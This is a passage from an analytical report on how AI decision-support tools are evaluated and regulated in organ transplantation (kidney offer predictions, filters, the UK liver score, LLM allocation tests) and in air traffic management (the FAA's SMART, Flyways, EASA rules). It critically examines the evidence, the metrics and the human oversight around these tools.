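Researchers in Berlin avoided this problem by choosing a different decision. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients* (Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues, 2022), a full article in *Frontiers in Public Health*, studied people who already had a new kidney. Doctors judged whether the patient's body would reject the kidney, or the kidney would fail, within the next 90 days. The hospital, the Charité, followed these patients, so the researchers knew the outcome of every case regardless of the doctors' answers.

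Eight doctors took part, four of them specialists and four still in training. Each estimated the two risks for 15 patients without help, then for 15 different patients with the tool's dashboard. The dashboard showed a risk score and how it had changed over the past year, a green, yellow or red zone, and the facts that had influenced the score. Together, the doctors assessed the same 120 patients with and without the tool.

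| | Tool alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for kidney failure | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AUC for rejection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Rejections caught, out of 25 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms for rejection | 29 | 16 | 12 |

The tool was better than the doctors at both predictions, although for rejection the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The doctors' estimates moved towards the tool's but didn't improve, and the doctors correctly predicted fewer rejections than they had without the tool.

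The way the researchers counted warnings may explain part of the drop in rejections caught. A doctor's estimate counted as a warning only if it was above 50%, while the tool's warnings began at the yellow zone, wherever that fell on its scale. Without the tool's help, the doctors' estimates averaged about six points higher than its scores, and with it that gap disappeared. A doctor who lowered an estimate from 55% to 45% to be closer to the tool's score would no longer be counted as warning of a rejection, even if the dashboard was yellow. The counting method can't explain why the AUC didn't improve, because the AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

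For rejection, the junior doctors' AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76 with the tool (p = 0.075), while the senior doctors' fell from 0.71 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Roller and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may be more open to new technology and senior ones more confident in their own opinions. That could be true, but there were only four doctors in each group, and the juniors saw different patients with the tool than without it, so the cases they assessed with the tool may just have been easier.

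The order was also the same for everyone, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results with the tool. The researchers deliberately included many patients who had problems. Rejections are rarer in an ordinary clinic, so a larger share of the warnings would be false there.

Roller and colleagues are hopeful about another finding, that the doctors and the tool caught different patients. Acting on a warning from either one would have caught 19 of the 25 rejections, including seven of the 13 that the doctors missed. But any second source of warnings will catch some extra rejections. The tool flagged 43 of the 120 patients, and flagging 43 at random would have caught about five of the 13, so the tool wasn't much of an improvement on chance.

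The case is much stronger for kidney failure, where the tool flagged only 25 patients and caught about half the failures that the doctors missed, whereas random flags would have caught about a fifth. Adding the tool's warnings to the doctors' own raised the share of failures caught from 63% to 81%, and about half the warnings were still correct. But no doctor worked with such a rule in the experiment, so it's unclear whether they would act on the extra warnings or learn to ignore them.

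### Do AI models choose different patients?

A study of kidney allocation compared AI with people who had "no specified medical training", according to *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article (Fetzer, 2026). Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) incorrectly reported the study as showing that AI chatbots and doctors disagree about who should get a kidney.

The study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), appeared in the proceedings of a conference on fairness in computing in June 2026. It tested nine large language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, on the same pairs of imaginary patients used in earlier experiments with people. All nine models were more than a year old when the news story appeared.

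In the simplest test, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. When nothing else differed, people and models mostly gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices differed more on dependants. Most people favoured patients with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose those with fewer.

The models differed more from people when a choice required weighing factors against each other. In a test with eight patient profiles and 289 human participants, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. Some models also decided by a single factor regardless of the rest of the profile. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but they could switch to the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had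 a history of cancer.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs in the simplest test, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, and the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets many different people against the same model asked 60 times, and one person asked the same question 60 times would also be fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or website would query a single model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters. That is a fair point about the effects of using such a model, but it doesn't show that the model is more certain than an individual person.

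Another test deals with this better. When participants could flip a coin instead of deciding themselves, people did so fairly often and the models almost never did. Offering the models other ways to avoid deciding, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most of them.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on choices made by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 76.7% of held-out choices after training, up from 58.0%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 77.6%. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

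None of this shows whether the people or the models chose better. Whether a 30-year-old would gain more years from a kidney than a 70-year-old is a question of fact, at least in principle, but no later outcome can show whether a parent should go before someone without children. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy is a poor measure for kidney allocation because there is no clear correct answer to compare with. A majority of volunteers can tell developers what many people find acceptable, but majorities can be unfair, for instance to heavy drinkers.

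Dickerson and colleagues state that they used simplified dilemmas and were not testing a clinical policy. The American rules do not use the number of children a patient has to choose between patients. The study is a good reason not to ask a chatbot who deserves an organ, but it provides very little evidence about tools that predict how long a kidney will last.

### When more acceptances are not an improvement

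UNOS, which developed the American network's live display, reports that acceptance at 15 pilot programmes rose from 16.8% to 19.7% on offers viewed through its mobile app. Thousands of kidneys go unused each year, but accepting more offers is an improvement only if the patients who get those kidneys do better than they would have done by waiting.

Whether accepting more kidney offers improves survival depends a lot on the patient. *A kidney offer acceptance decision tool to inform the decision* (2018) used a model to estimate that patients would typically have had better chances of survival if surgeons had accepted the offers they declined. But the advantage shrank or disappeared for kidneys with a higher KDPI, for patients with high priority, and in places with more donors. A tool meant to reduce nonuse is likely to encourage surgeons to accept these high-KDPI kidneys.

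Here is a made-up example. A tool leads surgeons to accept 100 more kidneys. Sixty go to patients who would otherwise have faced a long wait, and their chance of being alive in three years rises from 80% to 88%. The other 40 go to patients who would soon have been offered something better, and their chance falls from 90% to 84%. The expected number of survivors changes by

60 × 0.08 − 40 × 0.06 = 4.8 − 2.4 = +2.4

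If only 20 of the kidneys go to the first group and 80 to the second, the change is 1.6 − 4.8, or −3.2. The tool then causes a net loss of lives, even though acceptances rise by the same amount as in the case where it saves lives.

An extra acceptance may not lead to an extra transplant. If the next hospital on the list would have taken the kidney anyway, the acceptance only changes which hospital transplants it.

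A simulated offer can't show any of this. Researchers could partly address the problem by basing simulations on real kidneys that one hospital refused and another transplanted, because the outcome is known for at least one patient. These simulations would show whether a tool helps surgeons identify kidneys that did well. They would leave out kidneys that every hospital refused, whose missing outcomes also limit tests on past records.

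### A trial that could give an answer

To find out whether a tool helps patients, researchers would have to randomise its use on real organ offers and then follow the patients, including those whose surgeons declined the organ.

The best unit to randomise is probably a group of neighbouring hospitals that mostly draw on the same donors. Randomising individual offers would be simple, but the same surgeon would then see predictions for some offers and not for others, and what the surgeon learned from the tool could affect decisions made without it. Randomising single hospitals avoids this problem, but neighbouring hospitals compete for the same kidneys. If the tool makes one hospital accept more, its neighbour may get fewer and do worse, which would make the tool look better than it is. Randomising groups would reduce this effect but not remove it, because some kidneys would still travel between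 groups.

The trial should count every adult on the waiting list at those hospitals when it starts, whether or not they get a transplant. The main outcome could be the share who are alive with a working transplant three years later. Counting only the patients who got a transplant could give the wrong answer. Suppose that without the tool, 50 out of 100 patients get a kidney and 90% of those kidneys (45) still work after three years. With the tool, 60 patients get one and 85% (51) still work. Six more people then have a working kidney, even though the success rate per transplant is lower.

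Researchers should also report deaths separately, since a patient alive on dialysis is much better off than one who has died. It would also be useful to report the number of kidneys that go unused across each group's area, the number of late refusals, and whether the effects differ by race or age. Acceptance rates and decision times would help explain the result, but researchers shouldn't use them to judge whether the tool has worked.

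Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the tool raises the main outcome from 45% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,560 in each arm. Patients in the same group of hospitals tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The number needed goes up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

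where m is the number of patients per group and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 200 patients per group and a ρ of 0.02 (a guess, which researchers would have to replace with an estimate from the registry), the factor is 4.98. Each arm then needs about 7,800 patients in 39 groups.

With these figures, each arm needs more than 31 groups, however many patients each group contains. There are enough patients, since Canfield's webinar put the waiting list at almost 90,000 people in 2023, but the country may not have enough separate clusters of hospitals. Researchers could reduce the number of groups needed by switching the tool on at a random date in each group and also comparing each group with its own earlier results.

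The UNOS display is already available nationally, so researchers would have to test a new tool against it or get the control hospitals to agree to turn it off. They would also have to keep the model fixed, or at least record every change, because three years is long enough for a developer to replace it several times.

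## Tools in daily use

AI tools already advise American traffic managers, airline dispatchers and transplant surgeons on real flights and organs. Most of the published figures come from the organisations that own or sell the tools, and few include a proper comparison. This weakens what ought to be the best evidence about the tools, since people using them in daily work are under normal pressure and their decisions have real consequences.

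### The FAA's new planning system

In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company that already made software for airlines. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers two systems. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the decades-old software that the FAA's national command centre uses to match traffic to capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is an add-on that suggests changes to routes and schedules before aircraft depart.

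SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty, and predicts where there will be too much traffic. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA wants to use it to plan hours, days and even weeks ahead. It relies on predictive machine learning, not the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

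The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the agency would "slow roll this" and that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. On 10 November the FAA extended it to all 22 of the country's air route traffic control centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports.

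### Who can reject a recommendation

Suppose SMART predicts that a storm will block the usual western approach to Washington at 5 pm. It finds that a flight due to leave Denver in an hour would arrive at the worst moment and suggests a more southerly route.

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington then analyse the output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to the air traffic facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to use them. The FAA says in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* that local leaders can "accept or pass on" the suggestions. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

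Several people are in the loop, but they don't necessarily check suggestions independently. If three people each independently catch half of the bad suggestions, one in eight gets through. If the second and third assume that the first has done the checking, half get through. A local manager who receives a suggestion from the command centre has good reason to think that someone has already checked it, while a specialist in Washington may pass on a doubtful suggestion because the local manager can always refuse it.

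At a congressional hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit (MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). The airline's dispatcher presumably decides whether to use those suggestions. This account is consistent with the earlier one, but it makes it less clear who is responsible for catching a mistake. In October, members of Congress had asked the FAA how it would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*).

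### Ten minutes saved, compared with what?

When the FAA announced the national expansion, it said that SMART had helped find new routes for 180 flights since September. Each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days. Together, the two averages imply a fuel burn of about 480 gallons an hour, which is plausible for a mix of airliners and smaller regional jets.

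AVweb gives no baseline for either figure. A 10-minute saving could be relative to the flight's original plan, similar flights that day, or the time the flight would actually have taken on the old route, and these baselines can be very different.

In a made-up case, the airline's original plan has a flight taking 150 minutes, and SMART's route should take 140. The flight takes 146 minutes because of traffic on the new route, but the storm moves away faster than expected, and the old route would have taken 145. The FAA would find a saving of 10 minutes if it compared the two plans and 4 minutes if it compared the original plan with the actual flight, even though the change made the flight a minute longer.

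Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its old route, so the FAA would have to estimate it, perhaps from other aircraft that flew nearby. Estimating it is reasonable if the agency explains the method and applies it to every rerouted flight, including the ones that lost time.

The average can also hide large differences between flights. Scripps News repeats an FAA example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. Saving that much on such a short trip suggests that the original plan had a long detour or a long wait. If 40 of the 180 flights had saved 45 minutes each and the other 140 had saved nothing, the average would still be 10 minutes. SMART would then be very useful, but only on a few bad days.

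The 180 flights average fewer than four a day, in airspace where the three main airports handle well over a thousand flights daily. The total number of suggestions SMART made is also missing. If it made 200, managers accepted nearly all of them, which would suggest a cautious tool that its users trust. If it made 5,000, they rejected nearly all of them, which would suggest a tool that wastes their time.

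The figure also excludes flights that SMART didn't reroute. Moving an aircraft out of a queue helps the aircraft behind it, so the true benefit could be larger than the FAA claims. It could also be smaller if the rerouted aircraft adds to a queue somewhere else. Total delay across all flights matters more than the savings on rerouted flights, because SMART is meant to manage traffic as a whole.

Bedford told Congress that 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said that SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by replaying the day with only the forecasts that SMART had at the time. It would also need to replay days when SMART predicted a fast-moving storm that never came, because a tool that always predicts such storms would have predicted this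 one too.

### Fifty days into a ninety-day trial

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so couldn't comment on the effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

The main users are traffic managers and airline planners, and the FAA may have consulted them. But controllers have to handle the traffic the new routes bring, and they know things about their airspace that may not be in any of the 200 data streams. Workshops with controllers, for example, changed both the screen layout and the timing of the CODA assistant.

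Members of Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, made broader complaints. In October, more than two dozen of them asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered their questions. They wrote that frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days in advance "or not at all", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that a second letter asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability. The lawmakers also wanted to know why the FAA had started in some of the country's most congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler.

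The FAA expanded the system nationwide a month later, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had not yet received "any substantive information" showing that the agency had validated SMART before the expansion. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they also cited claims of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment to the press and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

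Officials told Davis that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion, and that a SMART operations centre reviews recommendations around the clock. At the December hearing, Bedford said the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that it was ready, Bedford named none, but said that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART was separate from the controllers' systems.

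That is a weak answer, because SMART's separation from the controllers' systems limits the harm it can do but is not evidence that its predictions are good. And if the tool was still in validation on 1 December, the FAA could hardly have finished validating it by 10 November.

Both sides of the debate over SMART's safety have exaggerated. Controllers still separate the aircraft, so SMART doesn't directly hold lives in its hands, and a bad suggestion will usually waste time and fuel. Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, overstated its role when he called it a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands", a remark reported in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). The lawmakers' worry that it might "hallucinate" information also applies more to chatbots than to forecasting models, though a forecasting model can still give a high probability to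 a wrong storm forecast.

But Duffy understated SMART's role. On 13 November a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours, and some people suspected SMART. Duffy denied that it was the cause, saying that the system "is not even plugged in" (Wilkins (2026), in *'Duffy Lied'*). He presumably meant that it doesn't feed into the controllers' systems. The FAA ruled SMART out for the same reason, which seems good enough to doubt that it caused the failure. Yet three days earlier the FAA had announced that it was using SMART in all 22 centres. A tool that changes where aircraft fly also changes how much work each controller has. If it sends ten extra flights through an area that is short of staff, the controller there has less time for each one, even if the software isn't connected to the radar screen.

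Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, told WWNO that he wasn't afraid of SMART going rogue but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. The FAA is still thousands short, and a better plan can only spread the work more evenly among existing controllers.

### What an airline dispatcher sees

Alaska Airlines has used ASI's earlier product, Flyways, since 2021, and ASI later expanded to Delta and United.

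Genetic Literacy Project's *The smartest person in the cockpit* (2021) describes one suggestion from Flyways. Brad Ward, a dispatcher, was planning Flight 1405 when a red box lit up on his screen. A storm cell near Oklahoma City was likely to become a thunderstorm around take-off time, and military exercises would close the airspace north of Amarillo. Flyways proposed another route, and Ward agreed that it was safer and more efficient, all within a few seconds.

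Software does this better than a person. Neither fact was secret, but a dispatcher following many flights at once might not have connected both of them with this flight in time. Alaska's dispatchers each track traffic, weather and winds on up to five monitors. They can also test their own ideas in Flyways before they pick a route, according to Rose (2026) in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*.

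It also resembles the 1994 experiment by Layton and colleagues, in which most pilots who could get a route from the computer accepted it without looking closely at the weather around it. Ward had years of experience and may well have checked the route properly. But he nicknamed the program "Algo" and called it the smartest person in the room, and someone who admires a tool that much might not look hard for its mistakes.

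In the same article, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. But in the experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, the combination did not, on average, do better than the better of the two alone. Dispatchers might be an exception, since they have information that the software lacks and get fast feedback, but that would need to be tested.

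Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first, but Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's operations control, told Rose that they came to trust Flyways fairly quickly once they saw the results. A dispatcher can see whether a flight arrived early and whether the storm appeared where Flyways predicted, but not how the flight would have gone on the other route. Some of that trust may therefore rest on savings that Flyways itself calculated.

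### Checking the airline's numbers

Alaska Airlines reported that its trial of Flyways, before it adopted the tool, saved an average of 5.3 minutes per flight and nearly half a million gallons of fuel, according to Popular Science's *The FAA just made East Coast flight routes shorter*. More recently, the airline told Rose that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours.

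A Boeing 737, the main aircraft in Alaska's fleet, burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour while cruising, or about 70 gallons in 5.3 minutes. At that rate, half a million gallons would correspond to about 7,000 flights, which is less than a week of Alaska's present timetable of around 1,500 flights a day. Unless the trial was extremely short, the 5.3 minutes can't be an average over all of the airline's flights. It is probably the average for flights that took a suggested route.

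The newer figures are less consistent with each other. At 800 gallons an hour, a million gallons is about 1,250 hours of flying, far less than tens of thousands. Smaller aircraft burn less fuel, but not by enough to explain the difference. Perhaps the hours are a running total since 2021, or the airline counts time and fuel differently.

A saving of a million gallons a year, spread over roughly 550,000 flights, is less than two gallons per flight, while a two-hour flight on a 737 uses well over a thousand. That is far from transforming the airspace, but the tool could still be worth paying for, and a few avoided diversions might be worth more to the airline than the fuel.

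None of these figures includes the share of suggestions that dispatchers accept. Even if Alaska published that rate, it would be hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 90% could mean that the advice is excellent, that dispatchers have stopped checking it, or that most suggestions are too minor to dispute. The rate would be more informative if the airline reported it separately for suggestions that turned out well and those that turned out badly. Accepting 95% of the good suggestions and 40% of the bad ones would show that dispatchers can partly tell them apart, while accepting 90% of both would show that their review adds nothing.

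The trial mattered beyond Alaska because the FAA chose ASI partly for its airline work. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" when the Transportation Department announced the contract. Airlines keep paying for it, which is evidence that they find it useful. But an airline can gain by getting its own flights out of a queue even if other airlines' flights take their place, while SMART has to reduce the queue itself.

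### Predictions beside a kidney offer

For several years, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) has shown predictions on the screen where clinicians at transplant centres in the United States view kidney offers. The predictions estimate how long the patient would wait for a better kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. McCulloh and colleagues tested similar predictions with simulated offers. The screen gives no recommendation, and the surgeon still decides whether to accept the kidney.

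UNOS reported that acceptance at its pilot programmes rose from 16.8% to 19.7% of the offers viewed in its app. This relative increase of 17% would be impressive if the predictions caused it.

Centres nationwide accept only about one kidney offer in a hundred. The starting rate was much higher, so clinicians at the pilot programmes were apparently opening the app mainly for offers that already had a chance. The acceptance rate therefore depends partly on which offers they open. Suppose they view 1,000 offers and accept 168, or 16.8%. If they later stop opening the 147 least promising offers, the rate rises to 19.7% even though they accept the same 168 kidneys.

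The UNOS figure may be accurate, but to interpret it, readers also need the number of accepted kidneys and the same figures for programmes that didn't have the predictions. Since July 2023, the OPTN's acceptance measure has also given every centre a reason to accept more kidneys, whether or not it has a new screen.

### Offer filters

Offer filters let a transplant centre decline certain kidneys in advance. For example, a centre that never takes kidneys from donors over 70 with diabetes can set a rule that screens them out, so the offer goes straight to the next centre. The network's software can also propose rules based on the centre's past refusals. The filters spare the centre some phone calls at night and shorten the kidney's time on ice by some hours.

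The usual measure of success is even more misleading for filters than it is for predictions:

| | Offers received | Kidneys accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Filter removes 400 offers the centre would have refused | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Filter removes 399 such offers and one it would have accepted | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the centre's patients have lost a transplant, but its acceptance rate is still half as high again as before. (These numbers are invented.)

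Judging a filter fairly would require measuring how long kidneys take to reach a centre that wants them, and how many never do. It would also require looking for the missed kidney in the last row, which nobody at the centre will notice because it never appears on their screen. A centre could check for such losses by letting through a small random sample of filtered offers and seeing whether its surgeons would have refused them all. If a rule was based on old refusals, this kind of check is also the only way for the centre to learn that its surgeons have become more willing to accept those kidneys.

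### A score that chooses the patient

The United Kingdom gives software a bigger role in allocating livers. Before 2018, a transplant centre that received a liver usually chose which of its own patients would get it. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used a score to rank adult patients across the country for most livers from brain-dead donors. Clinicians decide only whether to accept the liver for the patient ranked highest. If they refuse, it is offered to the next patient on the list, who may be at another hospital.

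The Transplant Benefit Score behind the ranking makes two predictions for each patient, using facts about both patient and donor. One is how long the patient would live in the next five years with this liver, and the other is how long the patient would live in the same period without a transplant:

benefit = years of life with the transplant − years of life without it

The five-year limit has a large effect on who comes first. Take two hypothetical patients, one aged 60 and one aged 30:

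| | With transplant | Without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60, over 5 years | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Age 30, over 5 years | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Age 60, over 20 years | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Age 30, over 20 years | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The assessment counts only the first five years, over which the older patient gains more and so gets the liver. The younger patient would get it if the assessment counted 20 years, because a young person might live for decades with a new liver. Being young also raises a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers the calculated gain.

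In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues note that livers did move from younger to older patients after the scheme began. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, they had called some of the score's results for cancer implausible, because a diagnosis of liver cancer could make a patient's predicted survival longer. A likely cause is that doctors put cancer patients on the list only if their tumours are fairly small, and many of these patients have a liver that otherwise works quite well. A formula fitted to their data can therefore link cancer to longer survival. If it then overestimates how long someone with cancer would live without a transplant, that patient drops down the list.

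The main defence of the scheme is that it did what its designers intended. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that death rates became more even across age groups. If older patients had been dying on the list more often than younger ones, giving them more of the livers corrects an imbalance. Supporters can also point out that 20-year predictions would be much less reliable than five-year ones.

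Those points are serious, but they don't settle the matter. Fairness could mean equal death rates on the waiting list or the most years of life gained, and the choice between them isn't statistical. The reply also doesn't address the cancer problem, which is a prediction error and would be wrong under either definition.

For an individual patient, this arrangement is harder to correct than the American one. An American surgeon can ignore a poor prediction shown beside a kidney offer. A British surgeon who thinks the score has underrated a 30-year-old has very little influence over the order of the list. The surgeon can refuse a liver offered to someone else, but it won't necessarily go to the 30-year-old.

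### Before and after

Most claims about these tools are based on comparing results before and after their introduction, but other things always change in the meantime. SMART is especially hard to evaluate because it started at the end of the summer. Thunderstorms cause many of the worst delays in the eastern United States and become less common in autumn, so delays around Washington would probably have fallen in October even if the FAA had done nothing.

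A comparison group can remove part of this effect. Suppose the average delay at the Washington airports falls from 20 minutes in August to 14 in October, while at similar airports without SMART it falls from 19 to 15. Delays fell by 6 minutes in Washington and 4 elsewhere, so the best estimate of SMART's effect is 2 minutes. This assumes that without SMART, delays would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which analysts can partly check by comparing the groups in earlier autumns.

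From 21 September to 10 November, the FAA could have compared centres that used SMART with centres that didn't. It then extended SMART to all 22 centres, which left no part of the mainland without it. Cutting the trial short lost 40 days of data and ended the easiest way to find out whether SMART works. Three days after the extension, the nationwide ground stop disrupted travel for an estimated 1.5 million passengers, which would distort any simple comparison of November with October.

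The same difficulty can make a useful tool look bad. The share of American kidneys that went unused rose between 2023 and 2024, when offer filters were already in use. But organ procurement organisations may have recovered more kidneys from older and sicker donors in 2024, in which case the share could have risen even further without the filters. Conversely, deaths on the UK liver waiting list could have fallen partly because surgeons were getting better at preserving livers outside the body, which made more of them usable.

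The FAA could still make a fair comparison by randomly choosing days on which SMART's specialists record its suggestions for a region without passing them on. Comparing total delay on those days with total delay on the others would include the knock-on effects on flights that SMART's suggestions didn't change, and over enough days the weather would balance out. Some flights would miss a better route on the days without suggestions, but that seems acceptable, since all flights operated without SMART until September 2026.

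## What regulators and professional bodies require

No aviation rule required the FAA to run a randomised comparison before it used SMART. Regulators mostly require evidence that the software does what its developer claims, and a person who can overrule it. Being able to overrule the software helps only if that person can tell when it is wrong.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the technical rules for European aviation. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it sorts AI systems by how much they do and how much authority the user keeps, borrowing the four steps of Parasuraman and his colleagues. A conference paper by EASA (2026) also includes a Level 0, for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

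| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for the user | A forecast of take-off time delay |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | A recommended route around a storm |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the user directs and can override | Automatic set-up of an aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the user as they work | A virtual co-pilot |
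| 3A | Acts by itself, with a person who can step in after an alert | Several drones under one remote operator |
| 3B | Acts without any user | A fully autonomous flight |

A delay forecast is at Level 1A because it only adds to what the user knows. EASA puts a system that predicts flight paths for Europe's flow managers at the same level. A routing recommendation is at Level 1B, and so is a cockpit assistant like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, which proposes a diversion airport.

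Level 2 doesn't match this report's definition of a human in the loop. It covers systems that carry out a person's decisions, but also systems that make decisions themselves while a person watches. The most a system can do determines its level, regardless of its current mode. The CODA assistant for controllers would probably always be at 2B, because in its strongest mode it takes over tasks unless the controller objects.

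The line between 1A and 1B matters because EASA sees no need for special explanations at 1A. Suppose a developer removes the word "recommended" from a routing tool and just shows the expected delay on each of three routes. Most dispatchers would still pick the route with the shortest delay, but the developer could argue that the tool only provides information. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which should catch some of these cases.

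### What a developer would have to show

Under the concept paper, a developer first describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what conditions, including what happens when the system performs badly. The developer must also involve users' representatives in planning, design and testing, and document their involvement. The American controllers' union says it had no such role in SMART.

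The developer also has to define the conditions the model can handle and detect when the data fall outside them. Beltman and colleagues had too few records of extreme fog for their delay models to learn its effect. Under EASA's approach, a tool built on those models should detect such conditions and warn the dispatcher, whose training should cover what to do next.

EASA's guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval. For now, EASA also won't accept machine learning in the most safety-critical software, which excludes it from the top two of the four assurance levels used in air traffic management. This restricts tools that keep aircraft apart more than tools that forecast delays.

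From Level 1B upwards, the developer must identify which outputs need an explanation. Each explanation must be clear and valid, and help the user judge whether the advice is appropriate. It might cover the goal of the recommendation, the factors behind it, the source of the weather data, or a trade-off between fuel and time. Users should be able to ask for more detail.

The right time for an explanation depends on the task. A flow manager with an hour to spare can open a second screen to read one, but EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. Users then have to rely on their training on the system and can look at the explanation afterwards. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, similarly expect explanations in fast-moving situations to help mainly with later decisions.

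EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. This seems doubtful as guidance because it describes what users ask for, and those who trust the system too much may most need to see the weak points in its reasoning.

### The state of the European rules in 2026

EASA offers the concept paper as an early, non-binding view of what an applicant might have to show. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and more types of AI.

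EASA has started formal rulemaking on AI but has not finished it. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that are meant to work across different parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says a second proposal was due in 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each part. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference includes the first proposal but not the second.

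Existing law applies in the meantime. When a European air navigation provider changes its equipment, software or procedures, it must manage the change under Regulation 2017/373 and get approval from the competent authority. Providers of air traffic services must assess whether the change is safe. Other providers have the narrower task of showing that their service will behave as specified. A delay forecast could meet its specification and still be no better than a dispatcher's own estimate.

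### Which American approval applies to a planning tool

The FAA certifies software on board an aircraft as part of the aircraft's design. No equivalent certificate exists for a planning tool on the ground that isn't used to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Approval of such a tool depends mainly on who uses it.

The FAA reviews changes to its own air traffic systems through an internal process called safety risk management. A panel describes the change, looks for hazards, and rates how severe and how likely each one is. Managers then have to accept any remaining risk. If the panel finds that the change creates no new hazard, it records its reasons and the analysis can stop.

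SMART belongs in this category. Much depends on whether the panel also considers the effect on controllers' workload. The FAA also buys, uses and evaluates the tool, so outsiders have little basis for assessing it unless the agency publishes the analysis.

An airline's tool comes under the airline's own operating certificate. American rules require the airline to have an FAA-approved system for obtaining reports and forecasts of dangerous weather. So the FAA checks where the weather information comes from, but it doesn't normally certify the algorithm that suggests a route. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for future work and adds no requirements.

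### When transplant software is a medical device

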